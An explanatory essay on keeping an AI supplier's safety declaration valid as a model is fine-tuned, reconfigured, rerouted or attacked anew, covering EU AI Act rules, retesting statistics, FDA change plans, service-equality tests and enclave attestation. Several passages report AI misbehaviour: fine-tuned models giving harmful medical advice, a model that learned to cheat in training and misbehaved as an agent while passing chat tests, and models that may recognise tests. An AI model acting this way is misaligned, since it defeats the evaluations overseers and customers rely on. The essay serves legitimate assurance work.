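The email company could no longer rely on V's declaration once it fine-tuned V on its own messages. The fine-tuned copy might refuse phishing requests as often as the original, but the company would have no evidence of that until somebody tested the copy.

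### Changes that leave the parameters alone

Some of the largest changes in a model's behaviour require no change to its parameters. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators sometimes shorten or switch off that step to save time and money. Kaplan trained copies of the model on data with different proportions of harmful medical advice and tested each copy with reasoning on and off. One set of questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed.

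| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning on | Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

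The falls are relative to a copy with only correct medical training. A supplier that tested the 75% copy with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong. If it then switched reasoning off to cut costs, the same file, with the same fingerprint, would have given harmful advice 42% of the time. Kaplan harmed two small models on purpose, so the effect may be much smaller in commercial ones. But the results are a good reason for conditions C to name the reasoning setting, and for customers to check that they are using that setting.

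The product around a model can also affect its behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API, although OpenAI's documentation presents that API version as a way to evaluate the app's behaviour. Different system instructions or filters could explain the gap. A company that tested V only through the API could therefore be badly wrong about how V behaves in its own app.

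Filters are less of a problem for V's declaration because the company tested V without them, so the declaration still describes V's behaviour if a filter is removed. A supplier that tests with filters on gets a better figure, but that figure stops being valid when somebody changes the filter.

Customers are least likely to notice changes in how a company runs its servers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different outputs from the parameters Meta had released. Compression is one possible cause. Changes can also be accidental. In August 2025, an error at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different version of the service, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

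Deliberate routing could exceed V's limit without any change to V. If Example Models sent a tenth of all phishing requests to a cheaper model that complied with 15% of them, the service would comply with 1.5% overall, even if V refused every request it received.

Giving a model tools and memory takes it further from the conditions it was tested in. V's test used single requests in a chat, so it provides little evidence about an agent that can find victims and send emails itself. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat during training. After further safety training, the model looked well-behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

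Long use may also affect whether a declaration still holds. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks of repeated conversations. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for changes in the users' emotional states. The cause could be an update to the model or the users' growing history with it, and a supplier would need to know which before deciding what to re-evaluate.

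### New attacks on an unchanged model

If fraudsters change their methods while the file, the request bank and conditions C stay fixed, V's declared rate stays the same, because it is a rate for those requests under those conditions.

Suppose that by summer a new kind of disguise appears in 3% of real phishing requests, and V complies with half of those. These requests alone would give V a compliance rate of 1.5% in actual use. A declaration about the requests fraudsters actually send would become false. The narrower declaration about the bank would still be true, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge the current risk.

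Clause 10 may not strictly require a re-evaluation here, since V still conforms to Specification 7. Example Models should do one anyway. It gave reasons in its supporting file for thinking that the bank resembled real requests, and those reasons would no longer hold.

### Substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system, such as the CV sorter, is a *substantial modification* if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The Act's recitals treat the result as a new system that should undergo a new assessment, so the old declaration would no longer be enough.

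*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard the test can be to apply. In one example, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses it to consider staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate them in the first assessment.

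Several smaller changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

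Example Hiring would face the last of these questions if Example Models replaced V. The answer would depend partly on whether Example Hiring had planned for the replacement in its first assessment, so a provider has a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. Such planning is useful if the plan sets limits on the results. A statement that the model might change would not, on its own, be a good reason to skip a new assessment.

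A change to one product can also affect another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to trigger alarms about patients. A planned update to the first system may improve its accuracy and not count as a substantial modification. But the alarms may get worse, even though nobody has modified the alarm system, because the scores it uses now have a different meaning.

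The test is of little use for V itself. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems generally have no initial conformity assessment to compare the changed version with. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### The one-third rule for models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a supplier's own model broadly, as starting with its main training run and including everything the supplier does to it afterwards. The Commission would therefore probably count the sycophantic GPT-4o and the version OpenAI restored as one model, although they would need separate fingerprints in a declaration like V's.

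The broad view fits the supplier's duty under the Act to keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether an old test result still applies.

By contrast, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this is expected only in exceptional circumstances.

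Kaplan also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a change far below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one.

1. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
2. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations.
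3. Kaplan used 6,000 examples and went through them twice. At an assumed 500 tokens per example, that makes 6 million tokens and about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.
4. The fine-tuning therefore used about 830,000 times less computing power than the line requires.

The copy trained entirely on harmful data gave harmful answers to 53% of new medical questions, compared with 0.4% for the copy trained on correct data. Someone would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

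The rule is still defensible as a way of assigning paperwork. Computing power roughly indicates how much a model's general abilities have changed, and a much lower threshold could turn thousands of small companies into model providers. But the threshold is a very poor guide to whether a safety claim still holds, because it takes little computing power to damage a model's safeguards.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. If a company used little computing power to strip the safeguards from one of the most capable models, the Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

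Two details could produce odd results. A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute has to use a third of the Act's general thresholds instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly a seventh of the threshold for a modifier that knew or could estimate the compute. And if the email company fine-tuned V through Example Models' online service, the email company might not count as the modifier. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this may depend on who controls the parameters, so Example Models could be responsible for a change based on training data that the email company had chosen.

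### When is a changed system still the same system?

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act already contains a theory of what keeps a system the same over time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so somebody has to judge whether an updated system is still the one that the provider assessed.
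2. A human-made object stays the same because of what it is for and how it is supposed to work in its setting. Its parts can change. This premise comes from the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas.
3. For an AI system, working as it should means keeping a set of commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and robustness. How well it keeps them can rise or fall.
4. A system therefore stays the same if its function, its commitments and how well it keeps them all stay the same.
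5. Under the Act, the first assessment fixes the system's purpose and requirements, and later monitoring checks whether it still meets them. A substantial modification disturbs one or the other.
6. So the Act already uses most of this theory, but it lacks an overall measure of how well a system keeps its commitments.

The theory gives sensible answers in some cases where a fingerprint does not. If Example Models retrained V and showed that the new version had the same purpose and performance, customers would have little reason to care that the file was different. Conversely, switching off the reasoning in Kaplan's 75% copy did not change the file, but nobody should treat the resulting system as the same.

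Ferrario also finds that the Act has no general criterion for whether two high-risk systems in use at the same time count as the same system. That matters if two cloud companies run one model with different compression, because test results for one copy may not apply to the other.

The weak point is the overall measure, which Ferrario proposes to build by combining individual scores into a few broad levels, because small changes in those scores could otherwise trigger constant reassessments. Ferrario accepts that the weights given to the scores depend on the designer and the context, and that a product like ChatGPT has no single clear purpose from which to derive them.

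A combined score can also hide a failure to meet a declared requirement. Suppose Example Models averages V's accuracy on general questions with its refusal rate for phishing requests. An update raises accuracy from 80% to 84% and lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 95%. The average is 89.5% before and after, so by this measure V is still the same system, but it now complies with 5% of phishing requests. Publishing the score's weights in advance, as Ferrario recommends, would let an auditor spot the problem but would not prevent it. Example Models would do better to check the updated model against each requirement it has declared, whether or not it considers the model the same system.

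## Keeping a declaration valid after release

Example Models can keep its declaration accurate by leaving V available unchanged under its own name, selling updates under new names, and retesting whatever customers are actually using. This is more practical than never updating the model, which would leave the company selling a model with known faults.

### Fixed versions and expiry dates

Many suppliers offer dated versions of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, alongside a general name, such as gpt-4o, which they reassign to newer versions. A declaration for V should give a dated name as well as the fingerprint, because customers can specify a name in their software but can't check the model file against the fingerprint. But the supplier has to pay for servers to run old versions for a shrinking number of customers, and a customer who stays on V because of its declaration may miss the fix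 for a new jailbreak.

A dated model name is meant to fix the model's parameters, but other parts of the configuration can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, and collected the codes from 69,600 answers. The dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and one general name returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name.

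Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated name does not reliably identify a configuration. This seems right, but their conclusion does not show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and many of the codes could stand for different servers that give practically the same answers. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface. That is a pity, because a code with a published meaning would be an easy way to tell customers that something had changed.

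In the FactSheets proposal, Arnold and colleagues wanted every change to a service to produce a new version of the document, while the old versions stayed fixed. An auditor could then find out what the supplier had stated on any past date. If each code marked a change, OpenAI would have needed 223 FactSheets for one model name in two months, more than anyone would have read. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in most of the document automatically, which would make frequent versions easier to produce, but software can't fill in results for tests that haven't been run. A workable version of this rule would record every change in a public log and require a new test only for changes that could affect a declared claim.

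An expiry date is simpler. Example Models could state in the field for limits on validity that the declaration expires on June 1, 2027. This guards against unnoticed changes and a supplier that has become inattentive, but it requires a new test each period. It doesn't address a change made the day after signing. ChatGPT's GPT-4o had five major updates in about its first year, so a six-month validity period would be too long for a service that changes that often, though it may be reasonable for a fixed file.

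### Retesting without false alarms

Retesting after a defined trigger, such as new parameters or new system instructions, protects much better than an expiry date. Triggers can also be set during development. Under the EU's Code of Practice, suppliers of models with systemic risk run lighter tests at points they define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

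If a supplier retests a conforming model often, the model will sometimes fail by chance. Suppose V's true rate of harmful answers stays at 0.5%, half the limit, and the company retests it every month with 2,000 fresh requests. To support the 1% claim with 95% confidence, a test can have at most 12 harmful answers. V would pass each test about 79% of the time, so it would have a 94% chance of failing at least one of the 12 tests in a year.

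Larger tests mostly solve this. With 5,000 requests, the company could allow 38 harmful answers, and V's chance of failing at least once in the year would drop to about 7%. But 12 such tests would need 60,000 fresh requests, and the company's bank has only 1,000. Reusing requests every month would reduce the number needed, but the developers would come to know them, and later versions of V might do well on those requests and not on others.

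The company should also decide in advance what it will do if V fails. It can reasonably run a larger follow-up test, but it should not repeat the same test until V passes, for the same reason that a supplier should not publish only the best of ten results.

### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-developed system for approving changes in advance. A company that sells AI software as a medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the first marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The company can then make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

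According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of the modifications' impact. The methods include acceptance limits. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it still found at least 95% of the strokes in a test set.

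Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change and its effect on performance at the time of the first conformity assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification and the system does not need a new assessment.

Example Models could write a similar plan for V. This draft assumes that the company has built a much larger request bank and published a new edition of Specification 7 that refers to it.

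| Planned change | Test before release | Acceptance limit | If the new version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further safety training | 5,000 fresh requests, filters off | At most 38 harmful answers | Customers stay on V |
| New system instructions | The same test with the new instructions | The same | The old instructions stay |
| Compression | The same test on the compressed file | The same | The company keeps the full file |
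| Shorter reasoning | The same test at the new setting | The same | The old setting stays |
| Tools for sending email | Not covered by the plan | None | The company needs a new requirement and a new declaration |

After a successful change, the company would reissue the declaration with the new fingerprint and result. Customers would know beforehand which changes to expect and what the company had to show before making them.

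The first row is the weakest. The maker of the stroke software can list nearly everything that matters about its product, because the product has one job. But further training could leave V's phishing rate unchanged and make V worse at something the plan doesn't mention. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, would probably have passed the phishing test. More tests would help, but each would cover only a problem somebody had already thought of.

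A developer also can't describe its next training run as precisely as the device maker can describe new scanner images, because it may not know what the run will change until the run has finished. The plan can therefore set limits on a few results, but it describes the change itself poorly.

The most important difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas nobody would review Example Models' plan, and the company could loosen the limits whenever they became inconvenient. A large customer could partly make up for this by putting the plan into its contract, so that changing the limits would require the customer's agreement.

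### Monitoring, suspension and withdrawal

Fixed versions and retesting do little about new attacks on an unchanged model. To find those attacks, the supplier has to monitor how people use the model. The Code of Practice lists suitable methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. Arnold and colleagues proposed comparing a service's results in use with those from development.

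Monitoring is much better at finding examples than at measuring rates. If one message in 10,000 asks V for help with phishing, the company would have to read about 3 million random messages to find 300 such requests. An automated filter could search the messages, but it would miss the disguised requests that the company most needs to find. Still, a handful of harmful answers to a new kind of request is enough to justify a new test.

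The Code also requires a supplier to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one are exempt. The supplier cannot train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is sensible because independent evaluators have less reason than the supplier to overlook problems.

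If monitoring casts doubt on the 1% figure, Example Models should suspend the declaration while it investigates and withdraw it if the figure proves wrong. But customers may have saved the declaration months earlier and may never look at it again. The company could publish a status page listing each declaration's number, its current status, and the date and reason for any change. Customers' software could check the page automatically, much as a web browser can check whether a website's security certificate has been revoked.

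Such a page would cost almost nothing to run, but a supplier that withdraws a declaration shows customers, competitors and lawyers that the claim was wrong. A supplier that expects to be sued will be tempted to leave the declaration in place and quietly fix the model, so customers should insist on a contract that requires the supplier to tell them when a claim turns out to be wrong.

### Comparing a service with the declared model

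Customers can check some of this for themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether a service gives the same range of answers as a reference model. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues' main set had 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference model. Several are necessary because a model's answers are partly random.
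3. Collect the same number from the service, with the same settings.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets. For each prompt, compare pairs of answers position by position and count the matches. The distance is the average number of matches between two reference answers, plus the average between two answers from the service, minus twice the average between one answer of each kind.
5. Find out how large a distance chance could produce. One way is a *permutation test*, which mixes the two sets of answers together, splits them at random into two new sets, measures the distance again, and repeats this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the service probably differs from the reference.

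Suppose two answers from the reference model match in 14 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the reference model and one from the service match in only 11. The distance is 14 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 6. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, this test detected changes such as compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling a full-precision model from a half-precision one, which is only mildly compressed.

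Gao and colleagues used this test, with a stricter 99% threshold, when they counted 11 deviating Llama services out of 31. The 11 were all four of Perplexity's services, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

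A service that fails is different, but not necessarily worse. The size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on a coding test. The results are from the summer of 2024, so they are a poor guide to what these companies offer now.

Later work shows how hard it is to allow for legitimate differences between services. Companies choose their own settings and default instructions, and a test that treats every such choice as cheating will raise many false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for detecting a service that sends only some of its requests to a cheaper model. The method scores how surprising each answer would be if the declared model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, which legitimate settings tend to cause, and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

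With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in service charges, this method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Its false-alarm rate was 6.9% or lower on each of 26 honest services. Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitutions under the same allowance for honest settings, but the comparison used an adapted version of their test, which they had designed for changes that affect every answer. In one combination, the new method never detected that an older release of the same model had replaced 10% of the answers.

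V's customers could not use *API-TAIL*'s method, because it needs the declared model's parameters. They could use Gao and colleagues' approach if somebody supplied reference answers. The laboratory that tested V could check the file's fingerprint, save several hundred of V's answers and compare the service's answers with them every month. Some of the prompts should be phishing requests, because a company could route those to another model without changing its answers about Wikipedia. For customers without a trusted reference, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies the simpler problem of detecting whether a service has changed since the last check, at a cost low enough for regular checks.

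A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, applies Gao and colleagues' test. It warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples collected. A dishonest supplier might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising the tests as normal traffic, with varied accounts and locations. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that researchers do not yet understand the limits of these techniques well.

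### Proof that a test ran on a given model

Hardware can provide stronger evidence if the supplier cooperates. Some chips can create a *secure enclave*, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator can't read it. In a process called *attestation*, the chip also signs a record of exactly which software it loaded, and outsiders can check the signature.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to use enclaves for declarations much like V's. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record linking the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. Later, the developer also runs the service in an enclave, which will not start if the model's fingerprint does not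 match the record. Each answer then comes with a signature linking it to the tested model.

That last step matters most to V's customers because it would tie the model they use to the model in the declaration. But it was expensive in the prototype, which ran a compressed version of a small Llama model on ordinary processors. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without one. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor (GPU), but the listed prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The prototype was also about 100 times slower.

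Newer chips can avoid most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the machine's text output by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard software. They did not measure the time needed for attestation or test whether the protection was secure. They used a single machine with eight GPUs, so the slowdown for the largest models, which need many machines, is less certain.

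In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* the first test of this kind on a company's proprietary model with another organisation's private questions. The evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its parameters. Google did not see the questions, which came from a part of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before.

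The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal, because Google supplied the model, the cloud computers and the service that verified the attestation, and they could not inspect some of its code. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation process. Trask and colleagues see the main obstacle now as the human work of negotiating agreements and reviewing code, not the computing cost. That work should take less effort as companies settle on standard contracts and software.

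Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are far too slow for most models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. If V were that size and its answers averaged 200 tokens, proving 300 answers would take about five years. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another full proof system took 388 seconds for one run of a model that size. The paper's own method records a commitment to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and produces about 3.4 MB of proof, but it opens only a small part of the calculation for checking.

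All these methods prove that a particular computation took place, but not that the test was good. If Example Models' grader missed most of V's harmful answers, an enclave would still attach a valid signature to the wrong figure. The signature also can't show that the requests resembled real ones, that the testers tried hard enough, or that V didn't recognise the test. It does stop the company from swapping the model, editing the result or changing the questions afterwards. If the public log recorded every run, not just those the company chose to publish, it would also expose a supplier that ran ten tests and reported one.

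### What suppliers promise now

Suppliers' promises about changes mostly concern availability. Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation stated that models with the same date in their name were identical on every platform and did not change. Anthropic also promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In its Gemini documentation, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before a model name ending in "latest" switched to a new version. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations.

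These promises are useful but do not cover every kind of change. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 gave some customers worse answers even though the model's dated name did not change. Sixty days is also short for a company like Example Hiring, which would have to choose a new model, retest its CV sorter and perhaps repeat its conformity assessment.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It did so partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, but the preserved parameters would also help in checking declarations. If a customer sued over a model that had been off the market for three years, a laboratory could still test the original model.

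The EU's Code of Practice has the firmest rules on updating safety reports, but they apply only to signatories whose models have systemic risk. Each of these companies must list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Ordinary declarations could usefully include a similar list. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons, such as further training, new tools, new uses, serious incidents or better test methods.

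When a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Each update needs a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. The company normally has five business days to get the update to the AI Office, but can take up to 15 more if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

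These rules would catch many of the changes that could invalidate a declaration, but a supplier has some freedom to decide that a change is not "material". For example, a rise in V's phishing rate from 1% to 5% might not matter to an assessment of catastrophic risks, although it would matter a great deal to the email company.

The updates also go to the AI Office, not to customers. Signatories have to keep the technical documentation for every model the Code covers up to date and store it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the standard form has no field for test results. The email company would therefore need its own agreement with Example Models. The agreement would require Example Models to give notice before any planned change and same-day notice if it suspends the declaration, and would let the email company stay on V until it has tested the replacement.
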